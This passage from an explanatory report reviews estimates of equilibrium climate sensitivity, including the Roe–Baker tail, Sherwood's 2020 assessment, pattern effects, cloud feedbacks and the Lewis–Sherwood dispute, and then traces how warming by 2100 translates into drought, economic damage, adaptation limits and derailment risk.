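The thickness of the tail also depends on the prior, the probability that researchers give to each value before they look at the evidence. Roe and Baker show that their formula is equivalent to starting with all values of the gain equally likely. Starting with all values of ECS equally likely sounds just as neutral but gives high values much more probability. An ECS between 2 and 3 °C corresponds to λ between −2.00 and −1.33, while an ECS between 9 and 10 °C corresponds to λ between only −0.44 and −0.40. A prior that gives equal probability to equal intervals of λ therefore makes the 2 to 3 °C band 15 times as likely as the 9 to 10 °C band, whereas one that gives equal probability to equal intervals of ECS makes them equally likely.

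This difference would matter little if all the evidence were strong, but some of it is weak. Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher in Britain who has argued for a low ECS, gives an example in a blog essay (Lewis, in *Addressing misconceptions about Climate Sensitivity research*). He used only the evidence from warming since the nineteenth century. When he initially treated every ECS from 0 to 20 °C as equally likely, the median estimate was 8.5 °C. When he used a prior computed to influence the result as little as possible, it was 4.2 °C. Neither is a good estimate of ECS, but the gap shows how much the starting assumption can add to the probability of alarmingly high values.

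A second objection is to treating the relationship between warming and the planet's energy budget as a straight line. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another look at climate sensitivity*, argue that the extreme response appears only in essentially linear systems. When the gain is close to 1, the linear term nearly vanishes, so the next term, which grows with the square of the warming, can't be ignored. With that term included, the warming no longer goes to infinity at a gain of 1. A 2010 blog post with the same title calls the point elegant but adds that high sensitivity is still possible if the squared term is small.

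The effect is easy to calculate with the equation N = F + λΔT + aΔT². If λ is −0.4, the linear version, without the aΔT² term, gives 10 °C of warming. Including the term with a at −0.03 reduces the warming to 6.7 °C, and with a at +0.03 the equation has no equilibrium. The term matters little near the centre of the distribution. With λ at −1.3, the linear ECS of 3.1 °C becomes 2.9 °C if a is −0.03 and 3.3 °C if a is +0.03.

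Roe and Baker had tested this in 2007 by including the squared terms for the Planck response and water vapour. The effect was the same as lowering the gain by only 0.01 to 0.02, and it would have had to be about 25 times as large to remove the lopsidedness. Their reply to the critics, *Comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity" by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)* (Roe and Baker, 2011), maintains that non-linearity matters only for "exotic and improbable events". This defends the formula well for the middle of the distribution but less well for the far tail, which consists of improbable events and where the formula shouldn't be trusted. The objection gives no reason to expect a shorter tail, though, because feedbacks that strengthen with temperature, as they do in most of the models that Bloch-Johnson's group tested, would lengthen it.

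Anna Zehrung and colleagues find less need for the squared term. They fitted a simple model to simulations of repeated CO2 doublings in 12 climate models, and their preliminary results show that a constant λ is good enough for most of the 12. Their abstract is in the programme for *Climate Sensitivity, Radiative Feedbacks, and the Pattern Effect* (2026), a session at the European Geosciences Union's annual meeting.

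### The assessment behind the IPCC's range

In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put the ECS between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and the IPCC still gave that range in 2013. That changed in 2020, when Steven Sherwood and 24 co-authors published an assessment that combined all the main kinds of evidence. *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* (Sherwood and Forest, 2024) explains that the team estimated how probable all the evidence would be under each possible ECS. The evidence came from studies of individual feedbacks, from the warming since the nineteenth century and from past climates, mainly the last ice age and the warm Pliocene epoch about three million years ago.

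The result was a median of 3.1 °C, a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. Strictly, the team estimated the warming one would extrapolate from the first 150 years after a jump in CO2, which is usually slightly lower than ECS. All the kinds of evidence together counted against low values. Two of them also counted against high values, because studies of feedbacks rarely produce a λ weak enough to imply such values, and a very sensitive climate would have warmed more since the ice age than the Earth did.

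The IPCC adopted roughly these results in 2021, though its 90% range of 2 to 5 °C is slightly wider. Roe and Baker had predicted in 2007 that the range in the next IPCC report would not differ greatly, and it didn't. By 2020, however, the 66% range was only about half as wide as in 2013. Researchers had narrowed it partly by combining kinds of evidence with different weaknesses, an approach that the argument from feedbacks alone does not cover.

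The choice of prior still mattered. Sherwood's team first used a prior that gave equal intervals of λ equal probability. When they switched to one that did the same for ECS, the top of the 90% range rose from 4.7 to 5.7 °C. Sherwood and Forest say that such a switch moved the limits as much as leaving out an entire line of evidence.

The 2020 assessment also treated most feedbacks as independent. In the same European Geosciences Union session, Hugo Lambert and colleagues reported that feedbacks in models and observations tend to vary together. Accounting for this increased the uncertainty in the net feedback by about 30%. The effect on ECS was smaller, because the feedback studies are only one part of the evidence.

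### What the thermometer record can show

Warming since the nineteenth century looks like the most direct evidence of climate sensitivity. Rearranging the energy balance equation gives λ = (N − F)/ΔT, and N, F and ΔT can all be measured in principle. For 2025, the IGCC project reports warming (ΔT) of 1.37 °C and human forcing (F) of 3.1 watts per square metre. If the energy imbalance (N) is 1 watt per square metre, λ is −1.53 and the ECS is 2.6 °C.

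The forcing is the weakest part of this estimate. Airborne particles (aerosols) from burning fuel cool the planet, mostly through their effects on clouds, and nobody measured those clouds before industrialisation. If aerosols cool by half a watt per square metre more than assumed in the 3.1 figure, the ECS in this example rises to 3.4 °C; if they cool by half a watt less, it falls to 2.1 °C. A sensitive climate with strong aerosol cooling would have warmed about as much as a less sensitive one with weak cooling.

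The other difficulty is the pattern effect, which means that the strength of feedbacks depends on where the surface warms. Warm water in the western tropical Pacific feeds tall storms that carry heat high into the atmosphere, where it spreads across the tropics. Over the cooler eastern Pacific, this warm upper air limits mixing with the cooler air below, which helps low clouds persist and reflect sunlight. Warming in the west therefore produces a strong stabilising response, whereas warming in the east, or in the oceans outside the tropics, allows more mixing and thins the clouds.

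In recent decades the western Pacific has warmed more than the eastern Pacific. Almost all climate models predict that rising CO2 will eventually reverse this pattern. If they are right, the feedback observed so far is more stabilising than future feedback will be. Sherwood's team estimated the difference at 0.5 watts per square metre per degree. In the example above, that correction weakens λ from −1.53 to −1.03 and raises the ECS from 2.6 to 3.9 °C. Lewis prefers a correction of 0.35, which gives 3.4 °C, and cites a 2023 study by Angshuman Modak and Thorsten Mauritsen that found 0.30. He also points to recent work suggesting that the western Pacific may be more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the eastern Pacific. If so, the expected reversal might not happen, or might take a century, and many ECS estimates would be too high.

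The thermometer record is more useful for TCR, because TCR describes a climate that is still warming. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) compared the average temperatures of 1975–1985 and 2014–2024 in 31 climate models. Models that warmed more between those periods also had a higher TCR. The paper fitted a line through the models and used the observed warming to estimate a TCR of 1.81 °C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C.

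This is almost the same as the IPCC's estimate of 1.8 °C (range 1.2 to 2.4 °C). Including the record heat of 2023 and 2024 raised the estimate only slightly above the one based on data up to 2019. Several recent models have a TCR above 2.4 °C, and Boardman and colleagues find that these models warm too fast to match observations. They conclude that holding warming below 2 °C is still feasible. Sherwood and Forest stress that the models used in all studies of this kind share some errors, which also affect any line drawn through them. For example, most models fail to reproduce the recent Pacific pattern.

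### The last ice age and the Pliocene

A stable past climate avoids the problem of a changing energy imbalance, because N is close to zero and the size of λ is the forcing divided by the temperature change. In 2023 Hansen and colleagues applied this reasoning to the last ice age and obtained an ECS of 4.8 °C, mainly because of newer evidence that the ice age was colder than researchers had thought. Estimates of warming in the Pliocene, when CO2 was near 400 ppm, similar to today, have also risen, from about 3 to about 4 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. Taken at face value, the newer estimate also implies an ECS of 4.8 °C.

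*Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (Cooper, Armour and colleagues, 2026) argues that these estimates are too high for the present climate because the oceans warmed and cooled in a different pattern from today's. In the Pliocene, Greenland and West Antarctica had less ice, forests grew further north, and some coastlines and sea passages were different. These conditions caused extra warming in the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean, where warming thins low clouds.

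To measure the effect, they ran five atmosphere models with reconstructed maps of Pliocene sea-surface temperature and with a map of the warming that coupled models predict from doubled CO2. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in the energy budget came from the temperature pattern. The Pliocene pattern gave a weaker λ in all five models, by an average of 0.37 watts per square metre per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

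The Pliocene forcing was about 3.9 watts per square metre, of which only 2.2 came from greenhouse gases, and the warming was about 4.1 °C. A rough calculation from these figures gives a λ of about −1.0, equivalent to an ECS of 4 °C. Correcting for the pattern of warming strengthens λ to −1.37, which lowers the ECS to 2.9 °C. In the full analysis, the correction lowered the most likely ECS based on the Pliocene alone from 3.7 to 2.7 °C. The North American ice sheet had a similar effect during the last ice age, when it amplified the cooling.

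Cooper and colleagues then applied both corrections within the framework of the 2020 assessment. The median ECS became 2.8 °C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.4 °C and a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C. Under a middle emissions scenario, projected warming for 2081–2100 was 2.5 °C, with a 90% range of 1.9 to 3.2 °C. With the new estimates of ancient temperatures but no correction for patterns, the projection would have been 2.7 °C, with a range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C.

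This is the strongest recent argument for a shorter upper tail, because it is consistent with the colder ice age and the warmer Pliocene and explains why they need not mean a more sensitive climate today. But few temperature records exist from the Southern Ocean, where much of the correction arises. The top of the 90% range also still depends on the prior, rising from 4.0 to 4.6 °C when equal intervals of ECS are given equal probability. The correction applies only while the ice sheets remain, and Cooper and colleagues warn that losing the West Antarctic ice sheet could bring back some of the feedbacks that amplified Pliocene warming.

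### Stronger cloud feedback and a wider range

Wilson Kemsley and colleagues combined their estimate for high clouds, which showed no strong iris effect, with a separate one for low clouds. They estimated a net cloud feedback of +0.64 watts per square metre per degree, with a 90% range of 0.32 to 0.96, and a less than 0.5% chance that clouds reduce warming overall. The IPCC's central estimate is lower, at +0.42, and its range extends slightly below zero.

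To see what this might mean, put 0.64 in place of 0.42 in the IPCC's list of feedbacks. The net λ weakens from −1.16 to −0.94, and the warming from a doubling rises from 3.4 to 4.3 °C. That calculation ignores all other evidence. Wilson Kemsley and colleagues compared three ways of getting from clouds to ECS:

| Method | ECS (°C) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Regression of ECS on cloud feedback across 16 models | 4.92 | 3.42–6.42 |
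| Joint probability distribution for ECS, high clouds and low clouds in the same 16 models | 4.63 | 3.17–6.09 |
| New cloud feedback in the framework of the 2020 assessment | 3.35 | 2.46–4.98 |

The first two results depend heavily on the choice of models. The 16 models have an average ECS of 4.06 °C, which is already high. When the researchers applied a version of the second method to 46 models, the estimate dropped from 4.63 to 3.70 °C. The third result is the most useful because it also takes into account historical warming and past climates, which lower the estimate.

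Although the new cloud feedback is more precise than the one in the 2020 assessment, the width of the 90% range for ECS grew slightly, from 2.44 °C to 2.52 °C. Wilson Kemsley and colleagues found that raising the cloud feedback to 0.64 while keeping the old uncertainty widened the range to 2.69 °C, and the greater precision then narrowed it to 2.52 °C. A more positive feedback brings λ closer to zero, where a given error in λ has a larger effect on the estimated warming, as Roe and Baker described.

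Measurements of ice in clouds suggest, by contrast, that the shift to brighter liquid clouds restrains warming more than models estimate. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, used satellites to measure how much of the world's cloud is ice and then adjusted the models' feedback to match. The adjustment made the feedback from changes in cloud thickness and brightness more negative, at −0.43 rather than −0.18 watts per square metre per degree. It lowered the median ECS from 3.2 to 3.0 °C and the 66% range from 2.6–4.0 to 2.5–3.7 °C.

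That is a modest change in ECS for a large change in one feedback, again because other evidence constrains the estimate. Researchers still disagree about the feedback itself. Sherwood, citing studies from 2024, has argued that models probably overestimate this restraining effect because they misrepresent liquid water below its freezing point. Zhou and colleagues find that models underestimate it, and they get similar results with three satellite datasets.

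### Why low clouds have been disappearing

Low cloud cover has decreased markedly in recent decades, and the Earth absorbs more sunlight as a result. If warming caused the whole decline, the low-cloud feedback would have to be stronger than most estimates. In 2025 Hansen and colleagues argued that the darkening of the planet implies an ECS of 4.5 °C. Also that year, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared climate models with satellite measurements of the growing energy imbalance and found that models with a low ECS reproduced the trend poorly.

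Cleaner air is another possible cause. Aerosol particles give water vapour more surfaces to condense on, so polluted clouds contain more and smaller droplets and reflect more light. Cutting pollution makes clouds dimmer and can make them shorter-lived. In the energy balance equation, this changes F, not λ, but it could still point to a higher ECS. If removing aerosols has a large effect now, they probably offset a lot of greenhouse warming in the past, and accounting for that would raise the ECS calculated from historical warming.

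In *Emerging low-cloud feedback and adjustment in global satellite observations* (2026), Paulo Ceppi and colleagues conclude that human influence caused most of the decline, through falling aerosol pollution, the direct effect of greenhouse gases on clouds and the response of clouds to warming. The size of the decline agrees with earlier estimates of these effects, and climate models simulate similar trends. Cloud feedback therefore explains part of the decline, but explaining the satellite record does not require a much stronger feedback than researchers had assumed.

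This weakens the argument that darkening implies an ECS of 4.5 °C, but it does not rule that value out. The total energy imbalance is a poor guide to ECS by itself. Sherwood and Forest note that scientists know its size surprisingly well but do not know how to infer ECS from it, because that requires knowing the aerosol forcing and the pattern effect. The work of Ceppi and colleagues also fits with the cloud feedback of +0.64, which is near the top of the IPCC's 66% range of 0.12 to 0.72.

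### Lewis's lower estimate

In 2022 Lewis reworked the 2020 assessment and obtained a median ECS of 2.16 °C, with a 90% range of 1.55 to 3.2 °C. Sherwood and Forest criticised the study two years later. Lewis replied in *Comment on "Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (Lewis, 2025), which shows how the estimate fell as he made successive changes.

| Change, added to those above | Median (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
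|---|---|---|
| Original 2020 assessment | 3.1 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Different prior and corrected likelihoods | 3.23 | 2.3–5.05 |
| Lower forcing and a new conversion to ECS | 2.82 | 1.95–4.35 |
| IPCC's 2021 figures for historical forcing and temperature | 2.64 | 1.85–4.1 |
| Less cooling and more forcing in the last ice age | 2.48 | 1.7–3.9 |
| Newer model results for the Pliocene | 2.36 | 1.65–3.65 |
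| Revised Planck response and cloud feedback | 2.19 | 1.55–3.3 |
| Smaller pattern effect and weaker aerosol cooling | 2.16 | 1.55–3.2 |

The largest step concerns the straight line that modellers fit through 150 simulated years to estimate λ. Because λ usually weakens after the first decades, the points follow a curve, and the line meets the vertical axis below the true initial forcing. Lewis argues that anyone who uses the line's slope for λ must also use the line's lower forcing. Combining the slope with the true forcing, as he says the 2020 team did, overestimates the ECS by about 16%.

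Sherwood replied during the open review of Lewis's 2025 draft that the 2020 team had not used such slopes, so lowering the forcing would create an inconsistency instead of removing one. As a check, he noted that the team's feedbacks and forcing were close to those of the typical climate model, and that their ECS from feedback studies, about 3.1 °C, matched the models.

His broader complaint was that Lewis had reinterpreted the evidence in one direction. Lewis adopted the IPCC's newer figures where they would lower the ECS and argued for other values where they would raise it. For example, he reduced the low-cloud feedback but did not adjust for studies showing that high clouds restrain warming less than the 2020 team had assumed. Lewis answered that each revision should be judged on its own merits. He added that more than 80% of the reduction in ECS remains with the 2020 values restored for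 clouds, aerosols and the pattern effect, the three items he considers most debatable.

Lewis was right about some of the details. Sherwood had said that the new prior was the main reason for the narrower range, but Lewis shows that the prior widened it slightly. Sherwood and Forest had also written that Lewis used the historical record to rule out a high ECS, but his 90% range from that record alone was 1.2 to 7.6 °C. Sherwood conceded that they "might have got this wrong" in blaming the pattern effect for the lower estimate, and that the 2020 team's sampling method was "probably not optimal". Both sides agree that correcting the sampling made little difference to the final ECS.

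These points do not establish 2.16 °C. That value depends on choices that nearly all lower the estimate, and later evidence supports only some of them. Cooper and colleagues agree that the last ice age and the Pliocene point to a lower ECS than their temperatures first suggest, but still obtain 2.8 °C. Wilson Kemsley and colleagues find a stronger cloud feedback, while Lewis assumed a weaker one. His median lies just inside the bottom of Cooper's 90% range and below that of Wilson Kemsley's combined estimate.

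### Where the estimates agree

| Estimate | Central ECS (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Sherwood's team, 2020 | 3.1 | 2.3–4.7 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3 | 2.0–5.0 |
| Lewis, from the 2022 study | 2.16 | 1.55–3.2 |
| Cooper and colleagues | 2.8 | 2.1–4.0 |
| Wilson Kemsley and colleagues, combined evidence | 3.35 | 2.5–5.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3.0 | 2.5–3.7 (66% range) |

Every range in this table includes 2.5 to 3.2 °C. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent estimates would be, because Lewis, Cooper's group and Wilson Kemsley's group all started from the 2020 assessment and changed parts of it. Cooper's group kept its cloud feedback, and Wilson Kemsley's kept its treatment of past climates. The two groups' corrections shift the estimate in opposite directions by similar amounts, so combining them would probably give about 3 °C. Sherwood and Forest doubt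 that any study up to 2024 had really narrowed the range, since each chose one plausible set of assumptions and left out the uncertainty about that choice. The same caution applies to the narrower ranges published since.

All the estimates also imply that the feedbacks other than the Planck response, taken together, amplify warming. The bottom of Lewis's range, 1.55 °C, is still above the 1.2 °C expected from the Planck response alone, so even the lowest of these estimates does not support an S-curve that depends on strong negative feedback from clouds or water vapour. The highest central estimate, 4.92 °C, corresponds to a gain of about 0.75.

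Estimates of the ECS differ mainly because of uncertainty about how much aerosols have cooled the planet, whether the eastern Pacific will eventually warm as much as the western Pacific, and how much of the temperature change in past climates came from ice sheets and geography. If past aerosol cooling was strong, or if warming in the eastern Pacific is only delayed, estimates based on the thermometer record would be too low. If ice sheets had a large influence, estimates based on past climates would be too high. The choice of prior then determines how much weight the remaining high values get.

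If today's forcing of 3.1 watts per square metre stayed constant, the eventual warming would be 1.7 °C with Lewis's median ECS, about 2.4 °C with a λ of −1.3 and 3.7 °C with Hansen's ECS of 4.8 °C. A low ECS would give people more time and a larger carbon budget, but even at Lewis's value, two doublings of CO2 would cause about 4.3 °C of warming.

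## From degrees of warming to catastrophe

To forecast a climate catastrophe, researchers have to estimate how much people will emit, how much damage each degree of warming will do and how well societies will cope, as well as climate sensitivity. They also have to specify which catastrophe they mean, because people often mix up severe global loss (such as hundreds of millions of deaths or a lasting fall in living standards), the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. A forecaster can rule out extinction without ruling out collapse or severe loss.

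### From emissions to harm

The chain from emissions to harm has five uncertain steps: emissions, the response of the carbon cycle, climate sensitivity, the damage per degree and society's response.

Hausfather (2026) calculates in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that people would release about 2,800 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2024 and 2100 under the policies in force in 2025. The IPCC estimates about 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes, a ratio that covers both the carbon cycle and climate sensitivity. At that ratio, the emissions would add 1.3 °C to the 1.37 °C of warming that people had caused by 2025, for a total of roughly 2.6 °C. Hausfather's own figure is higher, at 2.9 °C, probably because of other greenhouse gases and the loss of cooling aerosols. Across the IPCC's likely range for the ratio, the same emissions would add between 0.8 °C and 1.8 °C.

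The last two steps estimate the harm caused by warming, and errors multiply across all five steps. Suppose the estimate at each step could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the final estimate is typically off by a factor of about 2.5. If the errors all go in the same direction, the final estimate is off by a factor of 7.6.

Much of the disagreement about catastrophe is over whether the steps are independent. If climate damage weakened governments' ability to cut emissions or protect people, a bad result at one step would make bad results at the others more likely.

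### Warming by 2100

In 2022 John Halstead estimated in *Climate Change & Longtermism* that current policy would most likely lead to around 2.7 °C of warming, with around a 5% chance of 4 °C and a well below 1% chance of 6 °C. Halstead notes that a few years earlier, current policy had seemed likely to lead to 4 °C, with a more than 10% chance of 6 °C. Halstead wrote the report as research for *What We Owe the Future*, a book about longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority.

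Projections have changed little since then. Each year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much warming current policies and countries' pledges would lead to. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) gives the 2025 figures, and Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports the latest ones. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, reports a similar 2026 estimate from Climate Action Tracker, which follows governments' policies.

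Hausfather's own projections use a new set of scenarios that climate modellers will run for the next IPCC assessment. The medium scenario assumes policies stay as they were in 2025, and the high one assumes a plausible rollback of them. Hausfather ran both through FaIR, a simple climate model, using 841 versions chosen to match past warming and the IPCC's range for ECS.

| Projection | Assumption | Warming by 2100 (°C) |
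|---|---|---|
| Halstead, 2022 | Current policies | About 2.7 |
| UNEP, 2025 | Current policies | 2.8 |
| UNEP, 2025 | Full delivery of pledges | 2.3–2.5 |
| UNEP, 2026 | Current policies | 2.8 |
| UNEP, 2026 | Pledges | 2.6 |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | Current policies | 2.6 |
| Hausfather, 2026, medium | Policies frozen at 2025 levels | 2.9 (90% range 2.2–3.9) |
| Hausfather, 2026, high | Rollback of policies | 3.3 (90% range 2.6–4.4) |

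The groups use different methods, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 °C between their estimates mean little. The rise in UNEP's figure for pledges may partly reflect the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2026, which UNEP had expected to add about 0.1 °C.

In the medium scenario, Hausfather finds about a 3% chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100. The published range for the high scenario implies a chance of roughly 10 to 15%. Hausfather gives no odds for 6 °C by 2100, but a lognormal curve (a bell curve in the logarithm of the warming) fitted to either scenario's range puts them below 0.1%. That figure is only a rough guide, because 841 model runs are too few to measure the frequency of outcomes rarer than one in 841, and a fitted curve can't account for processes the model leaves out.

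Small omissions greatly affect the estimated chance of extreme warming. Abernethy and colleagues estimated that natural emissions from permafrost, wetlands, fresh water and wildfires could add 0.2 to 0.4 °C by 2100. Shifting the whole medium range up by 0.3 °C would raise the chance of 4 °C from 3% to about 9%, though this overstates the effect if FaIR already includes some of those emissions. The next generation of climate models should reduce the problem, because those with a carbon cycle will calculate the CO2 concentration from emissions. But modellers will still set methane concentrations in advance, so extra methane from wetlands will not add to the simulated warming.

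Even if warming is unlikely to exceed 4 °C this century, the odds worsen after 2100, because warming continues for as long as people emit CO2. In the medium scenario, the chance of exceeding 4 °C reaches about 25% by 2150 and eventually about 50% if emissions continue. In the high scenario, it is about 60% by 2150 and 95% by 2300, and the chance of exceeding 5 °C by 2150 is about 20%.

The world can no longer keep warming below 1.5 °C. On the lowest path still open, warming would probably peak at 1.7 to 1.8 °C and have about an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100, according to the summary of UNEP's 2026 assessment reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). To follow that path, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but they have pledged cuts of only 11 to 15%. They would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the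 air over the century, and UNEP is uncertain whether they could.

### Why the highest scenario fell

For more than a decade, many studies of climate damage used a scenario called RCP8.5, or its successor SSP5-8.5. In SSP5-8.5, annual CO2 emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes in 2100, and Hausfather calculates warming of 4.6 to 4.7 °C. In the new high scenario, emissions reach only 55 billion tonnes a year, and their total over the century is half as large. When the developers of the new scenario dropped the old one in 2026, President Donald Trump presented this as an admission that the UN's climate projections had been wrong.

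Hausfather and colleagues explain that RCP8.5 was meant as a worst case. Researchers chose it in 2011 from about the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy, and it required a fivefold increase in coal use. Poor communication between energy modellers and climate scientists then led many people to treat it as "business as usual". Damage forecasts that treated it this way were overstated, even where the climate models behind them were sound.

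Part of the change is real progress. The average scenario without climate policy gave about 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, so Hausfather and colleagues credit cheaper clean energy and climate policy with lowering expected warming by around 0.7 °C. The other 1 °C of the difference between RCP8.5 and current policies was never likely to happen. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives similar reasons for lowering the top scenario: actual emissions followed a middle path, renewable energy grew faster than expected, and governments introduced some climate policy.

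The new high scenario isn't an upper limit either. Its developers assign no probability to any of their scenarios and accept that emissions could fall outside the range. Halstead considers a much more extreme case, in which people burn all recoverable fossil fuel, estimated at 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. The most likely warming would then be 7 °C, with a one in six chance of more than 9.5 °C. Emissions in the high scenario total about 1 trillion tonnes of carbon by 2100. At today's rate of emissions, burning 3 trillion tonnes would take more than 250 years.

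Halstead finds it hard to construct a plausible path to that outcome, because coal mining technology would have to improve greatly while progress in clean energy slowed dramatically. The fall in the highest scenario supports this judgement. The supply of fossil fuel does limit warming, but the 7 °C figure implies that the limit is several degrees above anything modern societies have experienced.

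### Extremes that a global average can hide

Lower forecasts of global average temperature are only partly reassuring, because the harm to farmers and cities also depends on local droughts, floods and heat. Climate models give different estimates of how much of each a given amount of warming will bring.

*Limiting global warming to 2C would not 'rule out' extreme impacts* (Tandon, 2026) describes a study of this that Emanuele Bevacqua and three colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They compared how 42 climate models simulated a world 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation, then compared the worst results with the average of all the models at 3 and 4 °C. They looked at three hazards that could have global effects.

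| Hazard | Models in which 2 °C is worse than the average at 3 or 4 °C |
|---|---|
| Drought in the main grain-growing regions | 10 of 42 exceed the average at 4 °C |
| Fire weather in the world's forests | 4 of 42 exceed the average at 3 °C, none at 4 °C |
| Extreme rain in densely populated areas | None exceed the average at 4 °C |

In the worst cases, drought in the grain-growing regions could become more than 50% more frequent, according to Nature Asia (2026). This matters more for a catastrophe forecast than a bad drought in one country, because a country with a poor harvest can normally import food from places that had a good one.

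The comparison sets unusually bad results at 2 °C against average results at 4 °C, as the scientist Christian Franzke points out in Live Science's *Extreme wildfires, droughts and storms could happen even under moderate global warming*. Unusually bad results at 4 °C would be worse still. Jakob Zscheischler, one of Bevacqua's co-authors, told CLICCS (2026) that the findings do not mean 2 °C would be as severe overall as much greater warming. The share of models, ten out of 42, is also not a 24% probability, because the models share errors. Erich Fischer, another co-author, still expects a result near the middle.

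The study shows that uncertainty remains even after the temperature is known. It also exposes a weakness in damage estimates. Tandon reports that a major international project on climate impacts uses only a small selection of climate models, which probably leaves out the best and worst cases. Because different models gave the worst results for drought, fire and rain, researchers cannot fix this by adding a single pessimistic model.

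### The economic cost of 4 °C

Economists estimate climate damage in two main ways. "Bottom-up" studies add up the losses in separate sectors. A 2019 study by Jun'ya Takakura and colleagues covers river and coastal flooding, crops, undernourishment, deaths from heat, heating and cooling costs, workers' health and power station output. "Top-down" studies look for a statistical link between climate and total economic output. Halstead reports that bottom-up studies put the damage from 4 °C at about 5% of world GDP, while some top-down studies find about 25%.

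Both figures are losses compared with a future without climate change, and that future is much richer than the present. If income per person would otherwise quadruple by 2100, a 5% loss would leave people 3.8 times as rich as today, and a 25% loss would leave them three times as rich. Climate change would then have to destroy 75% of future income to bring the average down to today's level. Halstead concludes that average living standards will probably keep rising at any plausible level of warming.

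That conclusion depends on the economy continuing to grow. Halstead acknowledges that even the best bottom-up studies leave out tipping points, conflict and any effect of climate change on growth itself. An effect on growth would compound. Income growing by 2% a year for 75 years would reach 4.4 times its starting level, but if climate change cut growth to 1% a year, it would reach only 2.1 times that level, a loss of 52%. This is an illustration, not an estimate, but it shows how much the omission could matter. Hausfather reports that most of the latest scenarios already assume incomes in 2100 that are 10 to 25% lower than in the previous set, and the middle one assumes a billion more people.

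Halstead prefers the bottom-up studies because the top-down results vary a lot with the statistical model and rely on questionable assumptions. Halstead also argues that damage estimates have become more reliable now that warming above 4.4 °C seems unlikely, since researchers have studied the effects of lower levels of warming in detail. This argument is reasonable for gradual losses within one sector, but less convincing for droughts that strike several grain-growing regions at once, for which researchers may not have sampled the full range of climate results.

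Estimates of harm at a given temperature have also been rising. Hausfather and colleagues point out that the IPCC's latest review of climate impacts found higher risks at each level of warming than its earlier reports had, in all five of its broad categories. These higher estimates offset part of the benefit from lower temperature forecasts.

### What adaptation can do

Human adaptation reduces the harm from warming without lowering the temperature, although people who expect warming to follow an S-curve often count it among the forces that will make warming level off. A sea wall, a storm warning or a drought-resistant crop doesn't change any term in the energy balance equation. Cutting emissions does affect the temperature, because it limits the forcing. Adaptation could still make damage level off while temperatures rise, if people learned to protect themselves faster than the hazards grew.

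Food production is the best example of how that might happen. Halstead expects better farming to raise crop yields by more than climate change lowers them, so that people eat more on average than today even with 4 °C of warming. In support, Halstead cites a 2021 review of food projections by Michiel van Dijk and colleagues. But those projections end in 2050, when Hausfather expects only about 2 °C of warming in the medium scenario, so they are good evidence that farming can keep ahead of moderate warming but only weak evidence that it can keep ahead of 4 °C.

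Franzke told Live Science that better water policies could also limit the damage from drought in crop-growing regions at 2 °C of warming, but that the real world may bring "unanticipated bad surprises". A drought in a climate model is a shortage of water, and whether it becomes a famine depends on irrigation, food stores, trade and the money to buy imports.

Humid heat is harder to adapt to than dry heat because the body cools itself by evaporating sweat, which evaporates more slowly in humid air. Beyond a certain point, shade and drinking water no longer help enough and people need cooled air, which farm labourers and builders mostly cannot have while they work. Heat reduces how much work people can do outdoors long before it becomes deadly.

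Sea level keeps rising long after the temperature stops. Halstead gives 75 cm as the most likely rise this century under current policy and 10 metres as the rise over 10,000 years. Coastal cities can prepare for 75 cm. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet could add about 5 metres, which Halstead says might take 100 years. That would be nearly seven times as fast as the rise expected this century and would probably flood many large cities, especially in Asia. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that the collapse would take at least 500 years, which would give people far more time to build defences or move, though they would eventually have to do one or the other.

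Poor countries face the greatest difficulty. They are mostly at low latitudes, where heat stress is worst and many farmers depend on rain. Halstead notes that many of them have never had a sustained rise in living standards and that a significant fraction may end up worse off than today because of climate change. A global average can hide such losses. If a country with 2% of the world's income lost half its income, world income would fall by only 1%.

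The same warming can do very different amounts of harm. Researchers developing the new high scenario found they could reach similar emissions in either a rich world that relied on fossil fuels or a fragmented one with large obstacles to adaptation. They chose the fragmented world because they thought it more useful for studying severe risks.

### When damage weakens the response

Adaptation and cutting emissions both take money and political attention. Laybourn, Evans and Dyke (2023) argued in *Derailment risk* that climate damage could use these up. They defined derailment risk as the danger that the consequences of environmental change prevent societies from dealing with its causes.

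They drew a diagram of what determines how much effort societies can put into cutting emissions, adapting and restoring nature. Heatwaves reduce how much people can work. Failed harvests can cause poverty, migration and political unrest, and governments that respond by banning food exports spread the problem to other countries. All this reduces the effort available for climate action, which leads to more warming and more damage. Adaptation weakens this loop, since a society that copes well with a flood has more money and attention left for climate action.

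A separate loop works in the opposite direction, because a disaster can make voters and politicians take the threat more seriously and cut emissions faster. Laybourn and colleagues mark the overall effect of climate damage on political support as uncertain, because they found too little research to say which influence is stronger.

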